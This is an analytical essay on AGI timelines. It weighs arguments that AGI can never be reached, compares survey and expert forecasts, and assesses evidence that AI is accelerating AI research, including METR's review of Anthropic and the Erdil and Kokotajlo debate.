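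### What the International AI Safety Report says

Governments also commissioned a scientific assessment, chaired by Bengio, whose 2024 interim edition found no consensus on how to predict AI progress. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They disagreed partly about whether more resources and refinements of existing techniques would be enough, or whether AI needed new research breakthroughs.

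The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February with contributions from over 100 experts. It says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically. Its summary mentions shortages of data and energy as examples of what might cause a slowdown, and AI systems accelerating AI research as an example of what might cause a speed-up. Outsiders can see such shortages coming, but there is no advance sign of a missing idea, so a government that watches only for shortages could be surprised by a plateau, or by the breakthrough that ends one.

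## Arguments that AGI will never be reached

Past failures to build AGI cannot by themselves justify confidence that it will never be reached, so people who hold that view need other arguments. Some argue that machines can't acquire knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Others argue that learning to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computation, or that minds are too complex to model. Another objection is that the term "AGI" is too vague for anything to count as achieving it.

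### What "impossible" can mean

| Claim | What would establish it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle: no machine of any kind could be an AGI | A conflict with logic or with a law of nature | Nothing |
| Impossible with digital computers | A proof that no program can have some ability that AGI needs | AGI on another kind of machine, which Dreyfus allowed for |
| Unreachable in practice: a machine could do it, but people will never manage to build one | Evidence that every route needs more time, data or understanding than people will ever have | A cheaper route that the evidence doesn't cover |

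The first claim is the hardest to defend, because human brains are physical objects that already have general intelligence. Anyone who defends it has to explain why engineers could never build something that nature can produce.

The model for the second claim is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. The draft debate book *Will AI Succeed?* argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is beyond computers, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's has. Such a proof would also have to concern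 something that people can do. As far as anyone knows, people can't determine for every program whether it will stop either, so AGI doesn't need that ability.

Many arguments that AGI will never be reached go from evidence that nobody knows how to do something to the claim that nobody could. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, calls the first an "epistemic cannot" and the second a "logical cannot".

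### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Peter Denning, a computer scientist best known for early work on computer memory, thinks AI took a wrong turn in 1950, when Turing suggested that intelligence could exist in software without a body. Denning makes this case in *Turing's Mistake* (2027). The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes the main argument at length. In outline:

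1. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.
2. A computer can use only what is encoded in a physical form that it can process.
3. Tacit knowledge can't be encoded in such a form.

Therefore no computer can reach human-level intelligence.

Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. His evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to record everyday facts in a database. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says still weren't enough to turn expert systems into experts. His example of performance skills is a virtuoso violinist who can't tell a student how to play beautifully. Culture is difficult for the further reason that the assumptions behind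 a conversation come from earlier conversations, which had their own assumptions, and so on without end.

These examples show that people can't write tacit knowledge down, but they don't establish premise 3, because writing something down is only one way to get it into a machine. Nobody can state rules for recognizing a cat, but a network trained on enough labeled photographs can recognize one. Its knowledge is encoded in parameter values that no person worked out. Denning accepts that neural networks form their own tacit knowledge, which people can't read. The argument then depends on whether machines can do with their tacit knowledge what people do with theirs.

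The argument is more convincing as a claim about data. A network can learn only what leaves some trace in its training. Text contains plenty of traces of common sense but very few of how a violinist controls the bow. But cameras and force sensors can record a violinist's movements, and a robot can practice and have its attempts scored. Collecting enough data for thousands of physical skills might be slow and expensive, which is a reason to expect machines to learn those skills late rather than never.

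Denning also says that a robot without a biological body can't grasp how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but a system could match people across most cognitive tasks without that understanding. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* suggests describing intelligence itself as "an inner state that makes discernment possible". On that definition, no performance could show whether a machine is intelligent.

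Recent results count for or against Denning's argument depending on the kind of knowledge involved. Language models answer written common-sense questions about as well as people do, which the argument gives no reason to expect. AI's mathematical results of 2026 also count somewhat against it, because mathematicians can't fully explain how they sense that an approach will work, though people still supplied some of the guidance for those results. Robots still struggle with housework, as Denning would predict, but people who think robots just need more data would predict that too. None of these results is evidence about whether a machine can feel anything.

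So the argument holds for hand-written rules, but it does not prove the same of digital computers in general. Denning admits that how people hold tacit knowledge is "largely a mystery", which makes it hard to conclude that no machine could hold it.

### The cost of learning to behave like a person

The most mathematical argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that building AGI by machine learning is intractable. They don't claim that AGI is impossible in principle, because they accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation.

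A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a computer 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI under ideal conditions:

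- **Data.** Dr. Ingenia can draw samples of situations paired with what people might do in them. The samples contain no errors or bias.
- **Method.** Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- **Target.** A program that would pass is guaranteed to exist, and it fits in the available memory.
- **Pass mark.** The method only has to have a reasonable chance of producing a program that chooses a suitable behavior slightly more often than guessing would.

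In symbols, the program *A* passes if:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are suitable, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With a margin of 1/*n* and situations of length 100, a program would pass by succeeding 6% of the time.

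The Ingenia Theorem states that even this problem is intractable. The proof borrows a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies samples of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown in 2022 that this is intractable, given the standard assumption that a large family of problems called NP-hard has no fast solution. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

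1. Suppose that a fast learning method *M* can do what Dr. Ingenia wants.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give *M* its samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Run *M* many times and test each resulting program on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is no perfect program, because *M* would very probably have found something better than chance.
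5. This procedure would solve every such puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So *M* doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported this as a conclusion that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning, which van Rooij called "impossible" there. The paper's own phrase is "possible in principle but provably infeasible", so the argument belongs in the third row of the table. Van Rooij and colleagues are mainly arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable.

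Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that existing AI seems very human-like only to people who haven't tested it hard enough. They reason that companies train their models in a feasible amount of time, so the models can't have solved an intractable problem and must be wrong in an enormous number of situations that nobody has tested. They add that building separate abilities and combining them can't help, because a fast way of doing both would be a fast way of solving the whole problem.

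Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong at step 2. The samples in an arbitrary puzzle aren't samples of human behavior, so a method could be excellent at learning how people behave and useless on the puzzles, without contradiction. The proof needs *M* to learn from any samples that a fast program could generate, however strange the pattern behind them. It was already well known that some patterns are too hard to learn. For instance, cryptographers design functions whose outputs nobody can predict from examples.

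Human behavior has far more structure. People playing chess make legal moves, and photographs of the world have patterns that random dots lack. Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behavior" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The proof would also show that no method can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

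A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure, even very hard ones, so human behavior contains patterns nobody can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to carry out such procedures. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and removing them makes the problem artificial, like asking a student to guess the contents of a coded message without the key.

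The repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Networks designed for images learn efficiently from them because the design suits how images are organized. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, so at least one kind of learner has a suitable bias. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find one as good. He claims only that nobody has proved they won't, and he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible.

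Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to imitating human behavior. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing like a person. If AGI means matching or exceeding people on tasks, it could likewise come from training that scores a system's attempts, without reproducing the pattern of human behavior.

No result from 2026 can refute the theorem as mathematics, or any claim about how the required resources grow as situations become indefinitely complex. But the paper also claims that existing systems fail to meet its very low pass mark, which is hard to believe. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code means that it typically assigned a probability of about 40% to the correct next token, out of tens of thousands of possibilities. Writing code is only a small part of human behavior, but the paper also applies its conclusion to individual capacities such as language and reasoning.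 The theorem does not prove anything about human behavior itself, so how hard that behavior is to learn remains an open question.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), claiming that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the book and set out its argument roughly as follows:

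1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behavior of a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires such a model.

Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behavior depends on more than its last step or two and researchers can't describe it by averaging over space and time without losing information. They say that even an approximate model of such a system fails, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". If the error in a model doubles every second, for example, an error of one part in a million takes 20 seconds to grow as large as the thing being measured. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten seconds. If brains behave like this, it may never be possible to predict what a particular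 person will think in an hour.

Landgrebe and Smith also apply the argument to machine learning. They argue that conversation keeps changing with its participants and their purposes, so "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". In their intractability argument, van Rooij and colleagues grant Dr. Ingenia such a distribution, which Landgrebe and Smith deny exists.

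Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that brains are complex systems, but disputes the other two premises. His main objection to premise 3 is that AGI only has to produce results within the human range. It doesn't have to emulate a brain, in the sense of reproducing the steps by which the brain gets its results. There is also no generic brain to copy, and people differ a lot in how they think. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

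People also manage without the predictive models that Landgrebe and Smith demand. Friends can have a conversation even though neither can calculate what the other will say next. Rapaport argues that a useful model has to leave things out, since an agent that tried to account for everything would never act. Engineers also work with incomplete models, and have built steam engines for centuries even though Landgrebe and Smith count these among the systems that mathematics can't fully analyze.

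Rapaport finds that Premise 2 uses an epistemic "cannot" in place of a logical one. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". They expect mathematicians to discover new types, but say that leading figures have ruled out a revolution large enough to help, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. This is an appeal to authority, and the book contains no equivalent of Turing's proof. The complex-systems specialists whom Landgrebe and Smith cite also disagree with them, writing that such systems are algorithmic and that people can understand them.

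Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and nobody has found a law that rules out AGI. Humans are also a natural example of general intelligence, whereas perpetual motion machines have no natural example.

Language models are the best evidence against the book's argument. Developers built them without a model of the brain, so premise 3 is false for the abilities these models have. Landgrebe and Smith also say that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network that responds appropriately in any given conversation. Current models sometimes respond badly, so this claim may still be true if read strictly. But Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so as language models improve, they have to keep raising the standard for mastery or accept that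 AGI is getting closer.

The mathematical proofs are weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument than they seem, because Landgrebe and Smith think that computers can handle systems with strict rules, and computer-checked proofs follow about the strictest rules there are. Work that involves people and changing circumstances is a better test, and AI agents still fail on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Their scores have risen rapidly with no sign of a fixed barrier, but there could still be one at a higher score.

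The book makes a good case that nobody will ever predict a particular mind in detail. Showing that AGI requires such predictions would take a separate argument.

### Whether "AGI" names anything

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) object to the question itself. They write that the term AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology. They note that Mark Zuckerberg has said he doesn't have a one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI did define it precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender think the vagueness lets companies attract investment and public money for something nobody can hold them to.

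The computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*. For forecasters, this would mean that AGI's arrival can be dated only if people can tell whether it has arrived. If nobody can tell what counts as AGI, asking for its date is like asking when a city will become "truly modern".

If "AGI" has no definite meaning, then "AGI will never arrive" is as meaningless as "AGI will arrive in 2030", so this objection isn't really an argument for "never". It also doesn't fit any row of the table, because it concerns the meaning of a word rather than the limits of machines.

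Public arguments in 2026 gave Hanna and Bender a lot of support. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman's unusual test for AGI was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang and his critics could agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about whether AGI was here.

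The obvious reply is to choose a definition before asking for a date. Khoja's forecast of a near-perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, for instance, can be checked when its dates arrive. The tests that Burnell and Kelly invited the public to build would allow more forecasts of this kind. Different definitions give different dates, sometimes decades apart, but the question has an answer under each one. People often make a vague word precise for a particular purpose, as when a law sets the age at which someone becomes an adult.

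A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, and this is the more lasting part of the criticism. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates three things that researchers call generalization:

- A system works on data that its developers didn't use to build it.
- One type of algorithm works for many tasks, with separate training for each.
- A single system learns as flexibly as people do.

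Bender argues that researchers have repeatedly offered large datasets and varied collections of tests as evidence of general ability without showing that they measure it. ARC Prize similarly warned that a top score on its own games wouldn't prove AGI. A forecaster may therefore correctly predict when AI will reach a given score and still be wrong about when it will have general ability.

Another of Bender's claims has held up less well. She writes that the technologies sold as AI are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that grouping them under one name creates an illusion of flexible learning. This is true of a program that predicts protein shapes and one that recommends films. But one model, GPT-6 Astra, played games it hadn't seen, operated a computer and converted a proof into a form that a computer could check. The label doesn't explain this variety, although the variety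 doesn't show that the model learns as flexibly as a person.

People who say AGI will never be reached should, like people who name a year, describe a result that would prove them wrong. Denning comes close by predicting that language models won't achieve the aim of Turing's test, which he takes to be machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. But people disagree about how to judge that. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes some who believe that language models have passed the test and therefore think, some who believe that the models have passed but still aren't intelligent, and some who believe that they haven't passed.

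## Why forecasters with the same evidence disagree

At the end of 2026, informed people put the arrival of AGI anywhere from last September to never. Some of them disagree only about what "AGI" means. The others disagree about whether current methods are enough and, if not, how much AI systems can speed up the search for what is missing.

### Different milestones under one name

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it probably had. They were judging whether existing systems count as AGI rather than making a forecast.

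Surveys usually define their milestones. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey, of AI researchers, in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it repeatedly questions experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions every year in the State of AI Report, and the last of this year's nine is "AGI 2027". The dates below come from Sarma and colleagues and from Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026).

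| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | 2047 (median) |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 (median) |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | AI beats experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs | 2050 (median) |
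| Metaculus, early 2026 | The website's own criteria, which are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI | About 2033 (median) |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | Not stated | 2027 |

The 69-year gap between the first two dates is hard to explain, because an occupation is a set of tasks. Sarma and colleagues think the later date includes the time businesses need to adopt the machines, but they also cite the gap as an example of how much the wording of a question affects the answer. In 2022, respondents to the same questions gave much later dates, 2060 and 2164.

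Definitions don't explain all of the differences in the table. The panel's milestone excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, which should make it easier to reach than HLMI, although it also requires a higher standard of skill. Its median date is three years later than HLMI's, even though the panel answered more recently.

Lee asks how anyone can judge "AGI 2027" right or wrong without a definition of AGI. The State of AI Report graded its own ten predictions from last year and counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

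None of these groups has a track record on AGI, but they do have one on recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

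The panel's experts disagreed widely about mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The next year, AI solved two of the problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. This is a reason to expect the panel's other dates to be too late, though its forecasts for housework or long-term memory may not have the same error.

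### Whether scaling current methods is enough

Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether scaling current methods is enough for AGI, how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level, and how fast the economy will adopt it. They consider the first arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

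People who answer yes point out that scaling laws have held over a huge range of compute, and that larger models have become better at many things at once. They expect methods to keep improving, but only incrementally. Sarma and colleagues call this group scaling maximalists and say its members expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

One group of forecasters thinks that current methods will run into limits that scaling can't overcome, such as a poor grasp of cause and effect. Some of them expect a few targeted innovations to be enough, while others think artificial general intelligence will require an entirely new approach.

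The strongest sceptics also argue that current AI can't invent its own replacement, because that takes creative leaps only people can reliably make. If they are right, faster progress in the current kind of AI doesn't bring AGI any closer.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. They answered before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem or learned unfamiliar games faster than people, so the survey may not reflect what the field thinks now. The result also depends on whether respondents counted reasoning models, then only about six months old, as a current approach.

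According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on tests, but they disagree about whether the models will also handle new kinds of problems, reason about causes and finish long tasks with many steps.

### A worked forecast for 2035

A forecaster can combine the two possibilities in one formula:

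P(AGI by 2035) = P(current methods suffice) × P(they get there in time) + P(they don't suffice) × P(a breakthrough comes in time)

The breakthrough has to come early enough for engineers to build a working system with it. The numbers below are made up. The first forecaster trusts current methods and the second doesn't.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Second forecaster, if AI speeds up the search |
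|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| They get there in time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Otherwise, a breakthrough comes in time | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| AGI by 2035 | 0.72 + 0.06 = 78% | 0.18 + 0.12 = 30% | 0.18 + 0.48 = 66% |

The second forecaster goes from 30% to 66% without becoming more confident in current methods. The same change would raise the first forecaster's estimate from 78% to just 84%, because the change matters only if current methods fail. So AI's ability to do research matters most to people who think current methods aren't enough. People who hold the strongest sceptical position would keep the figure at 0.15.

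The two forecasters also have to agree on what counts as a current method. Suppose combining several known techniques gives models long-term memory. The first forecaster might count this as current methods succeeding, and the second as a breakthrough. Either choice is fine, but anyone who counts the same possibility in both halves of the formula will get too high a total.

### Patel's case that AI can find the missing ideas

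Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had argued for a year and a half that models' weak ability to learn was limiting their usefulness. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, which would more than meet most definitions of AGI.

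Patel changed his mind mostly because of mathematics. AI has done best on well-defined problems, where it can try many approaches and connect ideas from neighboring fields. He thinks AI research consists largely of such problems. A company that wants to make training cheaper or models smarter can test a method by running it, without understanding why it works. Mathematicians care much more about understanding, so a machine that only solves stated problems is less useful to them than to an AI company.

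His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already recognized the value of attention, its main component. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. A system that had read everything and tried every promising combination might have avoided that delay.

Backpropagation and reinforcement learning for reasoning also relied on mathematics or methods that were already old, though it is easy to see in hindsight which old ideas belonged together. AI could plausibly find breakthroughs that combine old ideas, but nobody knows whether continual learning needs that kind of breakthrough.

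Testing ideas is also slower and more expensive in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a proof without training anything, but some training methods show their value only in very large runs. Even OpenAI struggled for two years to make its large runs work. An AI that produced a thousand good research ideas a day would still have to choose a few to test at full scale.

### The objections Patel answers

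Later that month, Patel (2026) replied to his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who used AI at work every day, had written that the claims didn't match what he saw. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't do his video editing. But he thinks AI only has to become very good at AI research. It could then make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models would be able to do the other jobs.

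This answers the objection only if AI research can fix whatever makes models bad at video editing. If the problem is a lack of data about what makes a good edit, better algorithms may help less than Patel expects.

Cindy Wu objected that much of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat on. Patel replied that good measurements already exist, including pretraining loss, how many open mathematical problems a system can solve, and how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. He also suggested testing whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

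The video game test is a poor predictor of performance on paid work, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly but failed most freelance projects. Pretraining loss is also a poor predictor, because models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability.

Patel's better argument is that improvements in AI tend to spread beyond the tasks they were made for. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, and the same design also worked for general text and images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models later proved useful in many other fields.

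Wu also argued that Patel was ignoring how hard it is to get the right data. Patel replied that, in his study with Jerry Han, pretraining data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. His reply is reasonable for abilities that leave traces in text, but less convincing for skills people seldom write down, such as handling a difficult customer over several months.

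### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The main evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

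The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors.

If AI is responsible for the doubling, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of the usual progress comes from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

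Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times in informal polls.

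Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible and argues that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher, which would raise the overall pace by 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is probably larger, but not by much.

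People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of current ones, but it is a good reason not to rely on a poll of Anthropic's staff.

Tadepalli suggests that part of the acceleration came from more compute for experiments, which METR did not rule out. A company whose researchers have become more productive would naturally give them more experiments to run. Google DeepMind recently returned to the front even though its internal models had seemed weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which also suggests that having the best internal AI isn't decisive.

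The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but its size and cause are much less certain than a reader would assume from the headline figure. It also applies to well-defined tasks, and searching for a missing idea may not be a well-defined task.

### How large the speed-up would have to be

The second forecaster gave a breakthrough a 15% chance of arriving in time. If AI doubled the pace of the search from now on, the search would get through twice as much work by 2035. The chance of failure would fall from 85% to about 72% (0.85²), so the chance of success would rise to about 28%. That would bring the forecast for AGI to about 40%.

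The search would have to be about 5.6 times as fast on average to give a 60% chance of a breakthrough, and so a 66% chance of AGI (0.85^5.6 is roughly 0.4). Even if METR's finding applied fully to the search for missing ideas, it would raise the second forecaster's estimate less than a third of the way from 30% to 66%. The rest of the increase depends on whether the acceleration continues. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

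The part of research that AI can't do yet may be a bottleneck. If that part takes a fifth of researchers' time, research can't go more than five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents now finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

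John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described the same problem in September. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that a new model often looks like AGI at first but starts to feel stupid after about a month. In his account, each model catches up with people in some areas, and then its weakest areas limit what it can do overall. He finds it hard to predict how many more times this will happen.

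In the same discussion, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked why there might still be no superintelligence in 2036. He answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people can turn into a test, but never perform as well in the real world or solve continual learning. He thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces skills that carry over to other tasks.

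### Erdil and Kokotajlo

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. In late November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed how likely one is. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they mainly disagree about whether such a loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20% chance (he says 10% to 20% himself), and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

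Erdil doubts that AI researchers could keep the loop going with a roughly fixed amount of compute and real-world data. They would have to keep finding far more efficient ways to use the same resources, until ten years of progress took perhaps six months. He thinks this is possible but sees too little evidence to expect it. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to fully automating their research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterward and to remove current weaknesses such as data inefficiency. So he can agree with a sceptic about most of the abilities that current AI lacks and still expect AGI within a few years.

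Erdil also expects AI to keep improving. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any computer game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed. If he is right, LeCun's claim about the physical world will look weaker, even without an intelligence explosion.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Reports that he has moved his forecast to the 2030s are therefore out of date.

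The group's forecasts moved again after METR's assessment. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

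Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending recent trends, and most pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use figures from Anthropic and would all be wrong if those figures were misleading. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates implied. One could conclude from this that AGI is closer than the group had thought, or that its model isn't very reliable.

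Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also changed his forecast and now expects very rapid progress very soon. Tadepalli replies that METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly doubt the next step, from a system that excels at AI research to one that can do everything else, because that may require data from many other kinds of work. The assessment contains no evidence about that step, so it shouldn't change their minds about it.

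Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree with METR and still disagree about AGI. To tell who is right, forecasters would need to see what happens after AI does most of the research at a leading company. Kokotajlo's view would look much stronger if models then quickly became better at work that nobody had trained them for, and Erdil's would if they improved mainly on tests with clear answers.

### People who give no date or almost no chance

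McCarthy declined to give a date because he thought new ideas were necessary and nobody could predict when they would come. Hanna and Bender object to the question because they don't think "AGI" has a precise meaning. Sarma and colleagues don't endorse a forecast either. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check which forecasters are good at predicting it. Independent researchers also haven't systematically tested the most influential models.

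Without an estimate of the chance of a breakthrough, the formula gives only a range. The second forecaster's total ranges from 18%, if no breakthrough can come in time, to 98%, if one certainly will. The first forecaster's ranges only from 72% to 92%. McCarthy's position therefore makes most sense for someone who is fairly sure that current methods aren't enough.

Other people give AGI little or no chance of arriving in the next decade. Yarrow Bouchard points to the six unsolved research problems, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on their disputed proof about the computation needed to learn human behavior.

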